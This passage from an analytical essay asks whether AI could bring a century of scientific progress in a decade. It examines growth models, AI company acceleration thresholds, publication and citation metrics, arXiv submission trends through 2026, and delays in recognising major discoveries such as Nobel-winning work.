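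The difference is small compared with the progress they expect from AI. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology then rises about 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of progress at the baseline rate. The continuous solution gives a 33-fold rise, or 280 years.

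Research also needs laboratories and equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse add a version of the equation in which thinking accounts for 70% of research input and physical resources for 30%. If physical resources stayed at today's level while AI effort grew ten-million-fold, this version would still yield about 170 years of progress. But it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, which does not fit an experiment that takes five years however clever its designer is.

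The more basic weakness is the extrapolation. Bloom and colleagues' US record covers a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the model stretches the same curve to ten-million-fold. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a curve that flattens much sooner:

growth rate of *A* = θ × ln *S*

They choose the units so that, as in the main model, 1% more effort today speeds up progress by 0.75%. The curves agree for small changes in effort but diverge for large ones. If we ignore the fact that ideas get harder to find, ten million times the effort makes progress about 178,000 times as fast in the main model, but only 13 times as fast on the flatter curve. On the flatter curve, productivity would grow by 19.6% a year, compared with the 1.5% baseline given in the footnote.

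Even that rate is reached only at the end of the decade. If effort grows by the same factor each year, the pace climbs evenly from 1.5% and averages about seven times the baseline, so the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress. The footnote also leaves out that ideas get harder to find, which would reduce the total further. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that on this version the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear". Their main result therefore depends less on the exact values of λ and β than on whether vast amounts of extra thinking keep yielding anything like the historical returns.

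The baseline matters here too. Seventy years of 1.5% annual growth raise productivity to about 2.9 times its starting level. On Philippon's additive trend, which adds 0.9% of today's level each year, the same gain would take about 200 years. A decade that achieved this gain would therefore fall short of a century of progress on the compounding baseline but amount to about two centuries on the additive one.

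### Safety thresholds at AI companies

AI companies already face a small version of this problem. Several have promised stronger safeguards if AI starts to speed up its own development by a stated amount, so they need a normal rate of AI progress to compare with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of three companies.

| Company and date of rule | Speed-up that crosses the threshold | Baseline |
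|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" |

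In Anthropic's example of its rule, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold gain in one year, as much as two normal years would bring, rather than an 18-fold gain. Anthropic's rule defines progress in year-equivalents, as does OpenAI's, which compares the time taken to make the same advance.

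Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule: a company crosses the threshold when AI makes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. The rate is the gain in points between two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between their releases. The ratio of this rate to the trend depends on the index's scale, but the index has risen in nearly a straight line, so the ratio also gives the number of years of baseline progress made per year.

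They try the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier, or 43.6 points a year. Their baseline is the rise between two Claude models from March 2024 and February 2025, which was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well short of five. The ratio would have been 4.7 if they had taken the baseline from the next period, February to November 2025, when Anthropic's leading models gained only 7 points. Because the scores are approximate and a baseline drawn from two models is fragile, anyone applying the rule should choose the baseline period before seeing the result.

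Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, whereas the April 2026 version uses the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The new baseline measures AI's contribution better, since extra staff or computing power can also speed up progress. But outsiders have to rely on the company's estimate of the rate without AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies track the number of researchers they employ, how they divide up their computing power and the share of their research budget spent on capital, which would make such an estimate easier to check. Anterola and colleagues prefer a fixed historical trend, even though it will not isolate AI's contribution, because faster progress adds to other risks whatever its cause.

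Progress can also speed up without being able to keep accelerating on its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply an equation much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's to AI research. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional staff or computing power if each extra point on the capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate in September 2026 was 9%, though rising. A company could therefore cross a threshold for faster progress while still depending on ever more staff or computing power.

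Whichever years are chosen as the baseline, they have to stay fixed. Suppose AI progress speeds up by 30% every year, and a company compares each year's progress with the average of the previous three. The ratio will be about 1.65 every time, so a rule triggered by a doubling will never take effect. Compared with the first year, however, progress is more than twice as fast after three years, five times as fast within seven and ten times as fast within nine. A measure of scientific progress that always used the last few years as its baseline would miss a tenfold acceleration in the same way.

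## Counting papers, and the few that matter

The simplest way to measure the growth of science is to count what scientists publish. The records go back to 1665, and nobody has to judge which results are important. But a count gives a routine measurement the same weight as the discovery of the electron. Scholars have therefore tried to estimate how many first-rate findings a given number of papers contains. The best-known estimate implies that ten times as many papers would bring far less than ten times as many first-rate findings.

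### How fast the literature grows

Derek de Solla Price was a physicist who helped found the statistical study of science. According to *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), he first modeled the growth of science using the number of journals founded, and later used the number of papers. He found exponential growth, with a doubling roughly every 15 years, but expected it to level off eventually because people and money are limited.

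In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) made a more careful estimate from four databases. Web of Science is the most selective, and its records begin in 1900. Scopus is broader and begins in 1861. Microsoft Academic, which a search engine compiled from publishers' websites, begins in 1800. Dimensions is meant to cover as many kinds of publication as possible, including preprints and book chapters, and begins in 1665. For each year up to 2018, they counted everything published by then, took the logarithm and fitted a straight line to all four series together. The slope gives growth of 4.10% a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years.

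They then used segmented regression, which lets the growth rate change and estimates from the data when it does. Growth was 2.87% a year until about 1809, 5.62% from 1815 to 1881, 3.78% from then until 1952, and 5.08% since. The literature as a whole shows no sign yet of the levelling-off that Price expected.

The 4.10% figure is an average over three and a half centuries, and recent growth has been faster. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz, using Web of Science alone, found only 2.96% a year for 1980 to 2012. Over a hundred years, output grows 18-fold at 2.96%, 56-fold at 4.10%, and 142-fold at 5.08%. Anyone who uses the next century's papers as a baseline has to say which database and period the growth rate comes from.

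Changes in coverage can look like growth. If a database covers half of the world's papers and, ten years later, three quarters of them, it will show growth of 4.1% a year even if scientists write no more than before. Totals that start from zero can also exaggerate growth. If a database began today and output grew by 4.1% a year, its accumulated total would grow by more than 20% in the sixth year and by nearly 8% in the twentieth, because it held no older papers. Bornmann and colleagues dropped the first five years of each series, which looked to them like an artefact. Accumulated totals also hide bad years, since a collapse in output only slows their rise.

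The count leaves out unpublished research. The growth of the literature slowed during the Second World War, partly because governments kept research secret. AI companies may likewise keep findings to themselves. The count can also rise without more research if scientists split one study into several short papers.

Most of the growth in the number of papers has come from having more scientists. Fanelli and Larivière, in a 2016 study cited by Bornmann and colleagues, followed more than 40,000 researchers whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. After dividing the credit for each paper among its co-authors, they found that individual output had not risen. The number of papers has also grown about as fast as American research effort, which Bloom and colleagues estimate grew 4.3% a year. So the count has been much like a measure of how many people do research, rather than of what they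 find out. AI could break that link by letting the same number of people write many more papers.

### From papers to first-rate findings

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns:

*F* = *k* × log *Q*

Here *Q* is the total output of a field so far, *F* is the number of first-rate findings in it, and *k* is a constant. Rescher reasons that a new result matters in proportion to how much it adds relative to what people already know. A result that would have transformed a field with a thousand papers barely changes one with a million. Adding up these proportional gains gives a logarithm, so each doubling of the literature brings the same number of first-rate findings. Knowledge therefore grows only linearly when information grows exponentially, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* notes. Philippon's productivity figures follow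 a similar pattern, in which equal steps take ever more effort.

The law is the extreme case of a wider pattern. Rescher (2006) argues in *Quality Retardation* that the higher the standard, the more slowly the number of findings that meet it grows. For work that is important but not first-rate, he suggests a square-root law, *F* = *k* × √*Q*, under which important work doubles every 30 years if the literature doubles every 15.

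As usually stated, the square-root law is that a population of *n* people has about √*n* prominent members. Applying it to findings is a further assumption. Rescher traced the law to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *Rousseau's law*, a 2002 message to an academic mailing list, Furner asked where Rousseau had stated it, and noted that the linguist George Zipf had remarked in 1949 that the statement "seems to evade specific reference".

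The two laws diverge quickly. When a field grows from 10,000 papers to a million, the square root rises from 100 to 1,000, while the base-10 logarithm rises only from 4 to 6. The laws are easy to confuse. A review of one of Rescher's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the logarithmic law, then adds that doubling knowledge takes four times the information, which is true of the square-root law. Under the logarithmic law, doubling the knowledge in 10,000 papers would take 100 million papers.

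Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the idea on 19th-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people working in each field with the number of first-rate contributors among them. This test, too, concerns people more than findings. The logarithmic law held in both fields except in their early phases, when the square root seemed to fit better. So a field that AI opened up might yield first-rate work faster than Rescher's law predicts, at least for a while.

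Wagner-Döbler also found that the return on extra researchers fluctuated strongly. A ten-year test of a compression claim could therefore coincide with a boom or slump in a field that had nothing to do with AI. In mathematics, the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms grew at least as fast as the effort put in, while first-rate contributors became relatively rarer.

Rescher's other evidence is weaker. He points to the fairly steady number of major awards, but prize committees give out about the same number each year however much scientists discover. He also proposes estimating a finding's importance by how often it is cited. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that authors sometimes cite work to attack it, and that frequency of use doesn't measure importance, since a tool can be indispensable for a job that rarely comes up.

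Some support comes from outside the study of publications. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts a similar pattern for money and effort in any area made up of many dissimilar, one-off problems, and cites drug approvals among the evidence.

### What ten times the output would bring

Suppose that output has long grown by 4.1% a year. The accumulated literature then equals 1/ln(1.041), or about 25 years of output at today's rate. If AI raises output to ten times today's level and holds it there for ten years, it adds another 100 years' worth. The total goes from 25 to 125, a fivefold rise. Under Rescher's law, an ordinary year brings *k* × ln(1.041) first-rate findings and the decade brings *k* × ln(5.02), so the decade is worth

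ln(5.02) / ln(1.041) ≈ 40 ordinary years.

That is four times the usual pace, but a century of progress in a decade requires ten times. The first year of the decade brings about 8.4 years' worth of first-rate findings and the tenth only 2.1, because by then each new paper joins a much larger literature. Someone who checked after the first year would therefore think the decade was nearly on course to produce a century of progress.

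| Quantity | Gain over the decade, in years at today's pace | Gain over the decade, in years on the existing trend |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 100 | 40 |
| Important findings, if the square-root law holds | 62 | 40 |
| First-rate findings, if Rescher's law holds | 40 | 40 |

The last column is the same throughout because all three quantities depend only on the size of the accumulated literature, which would take 40 years to grow fivefold on trend. The middle column changes because first-rate findings arrive at a constant rate under Rescher's law. A century of them is therefore the same amount whichever hundred years one picks, whereas a century of papers can mean three very different amounts, as the baseline calculations showed. Producing a century of first-rate findings in a decade would take as many papers as the next hundred years would bring on trend.

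These figures assume that output would have kept growing without AI. If it would instead have stayed at today's level, a century without AI would add 100 years' worth of papers at today's rate, the same as ten years of tenfold output. The AI decade would then equal a full century under either law.

Rescher's law also describes science done by people, with a fairly stable mix of routine and brilliant work. Amodei's figure of a tenfold rise in major discoveries implies that AI would change that mix. A count of papers can't settle the disagreement, which would take a separate count of major discoveries.

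### Measuring content instead of volume

Some researchers have tried to measure the range of ideas in the literature directly. In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015), Staša Milojević counted the distinct concepts in the titles of a fixed number of articles from each period, so that publishing more papers would not automatically raise the count. She applied the method to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The range of concepts did not necessarily grow in the same periods as the number of papers, and articles by large teams covered fewer concepts than the same number by small teams. Fortunato and colleagues, reviewing this work in *Science of science* (2018), concluded that the range of ideas grows linearly while the number of papers grows exponentially. Rescher's law predicts the same pattern for knowledge, although a new phrase in a title is much less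 of an advance than a first-rate finding.

Writing habits can distort measures based on text. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an apparent narrowing of topics in biomedical papers largely reflected journals adopting standard article formats.

Johan Chu and James Evans looked at citations instead, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), which covers 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When researchers in a field publish more papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers rely on work they already know, so promising new ideas never get enough attention. If they are right, a tenfold rise in papers could slow a field's progress. But citations measure attention,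 and the old papers might remain the most cited because nobody has written better ones.

The best-known measure of this sort is the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised for patents. It rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing the work it built on. One takes all later papers that cite either the paper in question or any of its references, and computes

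*D* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

where *n*₁ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*₂ the number that cite both, and *n*₃ the number that cite only the references. If five later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and three cite only the references, the index is 0.3. It runs from −1, for work that merely consolidates, to 1.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers, using citations from the five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010 the average fell by more than 90% in every broad field, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. The fall made headlines as evidence that science was slowing down, but Rescher would expect a growing literature to produce a constant number of breakthroughs.

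Much of the decline may come from faulty records. When a database has lost a paper's reference list, it can't count later papers as citing those references, so *n*₂ and *n*₃ are zero and the paper scores the maximum of 1 if it has been cited at all. Holst and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), found that such records make up a shrinking share of the data and attributed the reported decline to them. When they checked the original documents, most did contain references. The decline also appeared when they randomized the citations but kept the faulty records. Funk and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains after those records are removed. The dispute also weakens the apparent support for Rescher, because the faulty records score as highly disruptive and so inflate the group whose size stayed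 constant.

Petersen and colleagues raised a separate problem in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023). Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a given paper and something in that paper's reference list. This lowers the index regardless of what scientists discover. AI is now changing citation habits too. Kusumegi and colleagues report in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) that scientists who draft papers with language models cite more diverse earlier work, including newer and less-cited documents. The index could therefore rise or fall during an AI decade without any change in how disruptive the research is.

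### Paper counts up to late 2026

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for an effect of AI on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The June 2026 study uses records of nearly all arXiv papers from the past 20 years, the full text of about 70,000, and the titles and abstracts of 380,000 from 2015 to 2025. It compares trends before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

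The number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but in other fields Brand found at most a slight and recent acceleration. Authors who were already posting before 2020 had their names on more papers each year, but the rise disappeared once Brand divided the credit among co-authors. Papers did not contain more theorems, either in total or per 10,000 words. More of them linked to code that others could check, but that trend had begun earlier and did not speed up.

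Brand also tested whether AI was making papers more reliable. AI agents extracted 4,800 proofs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looked for errors in each. If mathematicians were checking their work with AI before posting it, such errors should have become rarer. They were, if anything, more common in 2025 than before, and some looked easy to fix. Brand suspects that many researchers had not yet started checking their work this way. The model's mistakes matter less here than in most uses of AI as a judge, because the test only measures whether authors had removed the errors that AI can find. The study would miss gains inside private companies and in long projects still under way. Brand also did not trust AI ratings of novelty enough to rely on them.

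Bekkerman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 from 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines. Apart from changes in how often some words appeared, most trends from before 2023 continued with few detectable breaks. But their data end in 2025, and paper counts changed sharply soon after.

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, fitted a trend to the number of papers arXiv received each month up to September 2026, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays. An AI agent did much of the analysis. The monthly totals had grown by about 9% a year for three decades. Growth sped up in mid-2022, but only because of computer science. The number of papers in other fields kept growing at 8% a year until late 2025. Growth sped up again between December 2025 and February 2026, and the number of papers outside computer science has since been 17% above its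 trend. Mathematics rose most. In the first nine months of 2026, arXiv received 30% more papers than in the same months of 2025, and September's total of 40,363 was a record.

The break came just after companies released AI models that could work on long tasks on their own. The timing doesn't prove that these models caused it, but the differences between fields fit that explanation. Submissions in theoretical particle physics grew by 22% in 2026, up from 4% the year before, while growth in experimental particle physics fell from 14% to 11%. Single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. Quantitative biology, the arXiv category closest to Amodei's prediction, shrank by 3%, though it is small and most biologists post their papers elsewhere.

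Earlier evidence on individual scientists is more disputed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted language models posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. Their method dates adoption to the first month in which one of a scientist's abstracts looks machine-written. Contaldi reports the criticism that someone who posts many papers in a month is more likely to have an abstract flagged by chance, so the method can find an increase even when adoption dates are assigned at random.

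In October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. This will make its count harder to interpret, because any later slowdown may reflect the limit rather than the pace of research.

Even if the growth of early 2026 continued, a decade would not bring a century's worth of progress. If submissions rose by 30% a year for ten years, arXiv would receive about 14 times as many papers a year as now, and the total number in the archive would grow roughly fivefold. At its old growth rate of 9% a year, the archive would take 19 years to reach that total. By Rescher's law, the decade would bring about 19 years' worth of first-rate findings, provided that the new papers were as likely to contain one as earlier papers were.

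## Counting major discoveries, and waiting to learn which were major

Amodei's argument is about major discoveries, so testing it means counting them separately from routine work. Historians have compiled long lists of important discoveries, and several researchers have used such lists to estimate trends. The trends depend on who wrote the list and how the researcher analyzed it. The newest entries matter most for a claim about AI, but they are the least reliable because scientists may take decades to agree that a discovery was major.

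### Turning a chronicle into a rate

Anyone counting major discoveries has to choose a source, set a standard for inclusion, date each discovery and decide whether to divide the yearly totals by something, such as population. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, settled the first three by using Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's chronicle of 8,583 important events in science and technology. Huebner kept the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages, divided each year's number by world population and fitted a bell-shaped curve that allowed for population growth. The curve peaks in 1873. Huebner concluded that the world had already developed 85% of the technology it would ever find worth the cost, and would reach 95% in 2038.

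Most of the decline comes from dividing by population. Huebner's fitted curve falls from about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 to about 6 in 2000, but the number of events rises from just over 20 a year to about 36. Huebner also projected that in 2024 the rate would fall below three per billion, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. With eight billion people, that rate would still mean 24 important developments a year, compared with about one a year in the Dark Ages.

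Other divisors make the fall steeper. World GDP per person grew nearly tenfold in the 20th century while population grew less than fourfold, so Huebner regards population as the cautious choice. Dividing by research effort would make the fall steeper still, since research effort has grown much faster than population. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, object that a growing population should not make progress look worse when that progress reaches more people than ever. They read the undivided record as showing mostly rapid growth, although they too find that these data peak in the 1960s. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, treats the trend as a matter of what share of the world's people innovate. That share can fall simply because population grows fastest in countries with little research.

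A compression claim is about how much progress the world will make, not how inventive the average person will be, so the right measure is the total number of major discoveries, without dividing by population.

The total also depends on how finely events are split. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner concedes that some people would call this double counting, but argues that removing minor improvements would only make the recent decline steeper. The 37 entries hardly affect a list this long, since they are about 4% of the events that Huebner's curve gives for those years. In a list that averaged one discovery a year, they would raise the count for the same period from 23 to 60.

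The standard for inclusion is harder to check. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) called the list subjective. Huebner's defence is that subjective criteria do no harm if the compilers apply them consistently. Consistency is doubtful for recent years, because someone writing in 2004 knew what had come of the discoveries of 1845 but could only guess what would come of those of 1995. In a magazine article reprinted in Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Huebner answered critics that a development is probably minor if chroniclers of technology fail to notice it. But chroniclers may not notice major developments promptly, so a recent development they have missed could still be major.

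### What other lists find

In *Human Accomplishment* (2003), Charles Murray tried to reduce the influence of any single compiler by measuring how much space encyclopedias and other reference works gave to people in the arts and sciences. He arrived at about 4,000 significant figures between 800 BC and 1950. Stopping half a century before publication gave reputations time to settle. According to City AM's *Innovation alarm bells should not be ignored*, Murray also found a decline per head between 1850 and 1950.

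Averaging over many reference works removes individual writers' preferences, but not the habits that all such writers share. Their books have limited space, and they write to explain where ideas came from rather than to give each decade its fair share, so a period with ten times as many scientists will not get ten times as many pages. A stricter standard for inclusion has a similar effect even without a page limit, because under Rescher's law the number of first-rate findings grows far more slowly than the literature. A short list and a long one could therefore show different trends even if both compilers had judged every discovery correctly.

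Isaac Asimov's biographical encyclopedia covers 1,510 scientists and depends almost entirely on his own view of their importance. Cowen and Southwood describe a 1993 study by Bruce Gary that charted Asimov's choices over time. The total accelerated in the industrial era, but the rate per head declined in the more recent part of it. Asimov's series correlates at 0.85 with Huebner's. This agreement supports the broad shape of the trend, but it is weaker evidence about the last few decades, because both compilers had the same difficulty judging recent work.

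Sornette and Cauwels (2020), in *Are 'Flow of Ideas' and 'Research Productivity' in Secular Decline?*, built indices of the flow of ideas and of research productivity in the physical and life sciences, covering continental Europe, Britain and the United States from 1750 to 1988. The flow of ideas declines from the early 1970s and research productivity from the early 1950s. The decline in the flow begins less than twenty years before the series ends, so part of it could reflect slow recognition of recent discoveries, depending on how long after 1988 the underlying lists were compiled. The indices also rise and fall in waves that coincide with three industrial revolutions. AI would have to achieve much more to match a baseline taken from the top of a wave than one taken from the bottom.

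More recently, Alexander Krauss compiled a list of over 750 major discoveries, combining those that won science Nobels with others from textbooks. Krauss uses the list chiefly to argue that new methods and instruments make discoveries possible, which fits Amodei's emphasis on tools. The list is less suited to measuring the pace of discovery, because so much of it depends on how many prizes the Nobel committees award.

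### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

A count gives every included discovery equal weight. Collison and Nielsen (2018), in *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, instead showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might compare the Compton effect, which won the 1927 prize, with giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. In physics, 93 people judged 1,370 pairs, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018). A decade's score is the probability that scientists would rate a random discovery from that decade above a random one from another decade.

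Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, above those of later decades. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* reports that in chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the 20th century rated higher than those from the first, but with no clear trend after 1950. Clancy finds even the lack of a trend discouraging, because the number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, and the best discoveries from a larger pool ought to look better than the best from a smaller one.

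That inference relies on the committees having picked the best discoveries and on today's scientists judging them without favouring older ones. Older discoveries have had longer to prove useful and to enter the textbooks those scientists learned from. This advantage would make recent decades look worse, though it can't easily explain why chemistry and physics differ.

A more basic limit for testing a compression claim is that the method measures the average importance of discoveries, not their number. If AI brought ten times as many discoveries in a decade, each as important as those of the past, the decade would score 50%, the same as a decade with no acceleration. The judges' choices also do not show how much more important one discovery is than another. A statistician could convert them into ratings, as chess federations do with wins and losses, but a discovery that wins nine comparisons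 out of ten is not necessarily nine times as important as its rivals. Comparisons are more useful for deciding which discoveries to count. Judges could compare each new discovery with a fixed set of old ones and count it only if it did well enough against them.

### Testing a rate of one a year

Amodei puts the normal rate in biology at about one major discovery a year. If such discoveries arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* discoveries in a period when one expects λ is

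P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

The table uses this formula to show how often various results would occur. The second column of probabilities is for discoveries that are not independent but always come in pairs, one pair every two years on average.

| Result | Old pace, independent | Old pace, in pairs | Pace doubled | Pace up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more in one year | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5% | 97% |
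| 10 or more in one year | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 21,500 | 54% |
| 10 or more in five years | 3% | 11% | 54% | Almost certain |
| 20 or more in ten years | 0.3% | 3% | 53% | Almost certain |

Ten major discoveries in a single year would be decisive evidence, under any of these assumptions, that the pace had risen. But requiring ten is a poor test, because even at ten times the old pace, nearly half of all years would have fewer than ten. A threshold of five would be more practical, because a year would rarely reach it at the old pace and would nearly always reach it at ten times that pace.

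A doubling is much harder to detect. If one expects five discoveries in five years, ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and more often if discoveries cluster. Clustering is likely, because a new instrument or a rush of funding could produce several discoveries at once, even if, as Amodei thinks, most major discoveries do not depend on one another. Searching through many periods also makes it more likely that one will have a high count by chance. If the rate stayed at one a year for a century, there would be a 48% chance that at least one of its twenty successive five-year periods contained ten or more discoveries. The counting period therefore has to be fixed beforehand.

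The baseline is a bigger worry than chance. If the normal rate were two major discoveries a year, ten in five years would be expected. Amodei qualifies his figure of one a year with "perhaps" and gives examples instead of a full list. The examples fall under seven headings, but one covers several kinds of microscope and another covers both reading and writing genomes, so counting each item separately gives eleven discoveries. One of them, the germ theory of disease, dates from the 19th century. Amodei also credits "a few discoveries per decade" with the bulk of basic biological understanding, which suggests a stricter standard and a lower rate. Before anyone can say that the pace has increased tenfold, the same judges have to apply the same rules to the decades before AI.

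The choice of date can move a discovery from one decade to another. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s and detected it in 2012. A list could date CRISPR to its discovery in bacteria or to its first use as a gene editor. If AI proposed a hundred theories in the 2030s and experiments confirmed them in the 2050s, a list that dated discoveries by confirmation would credit none of them to the 2030s.

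Someone must also decide whether each discovery is major, which is difficult. For example, the importance of the possible gene-editing machine that Claude found in 2026 depends on what biologists manage to do with it.

### How long recognition takes

The Nobel Prizes give the longest consistent record of when experts agreed that a discovery was major. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) compared the publication date of each winning discovery with the year of its prize.

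| Field | Prize within 10 years: before 1940 | Prize within 10 years: after 1985 | Prize after more than 20 years: before 1940 | Prize after more than 20 years: after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The fitted delay grows exponentially, by 1.2% a year in physics, which doubles it about every 58 years, and by 0.8% a year in the other two fields. Becattini and colleagues project that by the end of the century the average age of physics and chemistry laureates would exceed American life expectancy.

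Santo Fortunato, one of the paper's co-authors, also made the point in a 2014 letter to *Nature*, and it set off an argument about whether physics was running out of discoveries. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries in Physics?* discusses the pessimistic reading. National Geographic reported that the astrophysicist Martin Rees read the trend optimistically. On the optimistic view, there are more prizeworthy discoveries than prizes, so the committees have a growing backlog.

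Becattini and colleagues think a queue is the less likely explanation for the delays. They argue that if breakthroughs had become more common, exceptional ones on the scale of relativity should have become more common too, and the committees would be unlikely to have made those wait. They also point out that some modern discoveries, such as graphene, won quickly. Clancy makes a similar point about CRISPR, whose discoverers won in 2020, less than ten years after their main results. But a committee can reward an outstanding discovery early even when the queue is long, so quick prizes don't show that the queue is short. The data on delays alone can't show which explanation is right.

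Delays also vary with the kind of discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) distinguishes things that scientists observed before they understood what they were from things that theory described before anyone observed them. The delay between completing the discovery and receiving a Nobel Prize was more than twice as long for the first kind. If AI mainly finds unexplained phenomena, recognition could lag further behind discovery than it does now.

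These delays leave every list short of recent discoveries, even if nothing has slowed down. Suppose physicists make one discovery a year that will eventually win a Nobel Prize, and the delays stay as they have been since 1985. Of the ten discoveries made in a given decade, no more than one or two would have won by the end of that decade, and at most four would have won ten years later. Collison and Nielsen ended their physics chart in the 1980s because, by 2018, only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize, too few to compare. Delays of this length would produce much of that shortage, though Collison and Nielsen took it as a bad sign in itself.

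Even after a long wait, a count based on prizes can miss major discoveries, because each prize can honour two at most. The medicine prize could therefore recognise no more than twenty in a decade. Amodei's argument implies about a hundred in biology, so most of them could never win, however important they were.

### Papers that wait for decades

Citations cover far more work than prizes do. A "sleeping beauty", a term that Anthony van Raan coined in 2004, is a paper that other scientists ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line in between:

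*B* = sum, from *t* = 0 to the best year, of (ℓ_*t* − *c*_*t*) / max(1, *c*_*t*)

Here *c*_*t* is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and ℓ_*t* is the height of the line in that year. A paper scores zero if its citations rise at a constant rate to their peak. If a paper has no citations until its tenth year, when it peaks at 20, it scores 90, which is enough for the top 1% of papers. If the same peak came in the fiftieth year, again with no earlier citations, the score would be 490, enough for the top 1,000.

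Ke and colleagues found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, although earlier researchers had treated sleeping beauties as rare exceptions. The scores spread continuously over several orders of magnitude, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption is at the far end of that tail. Scientists began to cite it heavily in 2002. They took 101 years to begin citing a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson heavily. Even the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete was not heavily cited until 1994.

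Some of these papers drew little attention at first because their results only became useful later. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way of making graphite oxide in 1958, and citations rose sharply in 2007, once graphene had become a major research topic. Even a wiser panel of experts in 1968 could not have foreseen that. The importance of a discovery depends partly on later discoveries, so no method can fully judge it at the time.

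However, lists of major discoveries become more reliable with age. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarises van Raan's earlier finding that the longer a paper goes almost uncited, the less likely it is to start being cited often, and that this chance falls rapidly. A late burst of citations also doesn't prove that a paper reported a major discovery, since authors may cite an old paper only as the origin of a standard technique.

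### Judging sooner

A panel of experts could judge an AI decade's discoveries as soon as it ended, without waiting for prizes. Its members would need to come from many fields. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, so specialists in that discipline would have been poorly placed to see its value. The panel should ideally not know which discoveries involved AI, although that would be impossible for well-known results.

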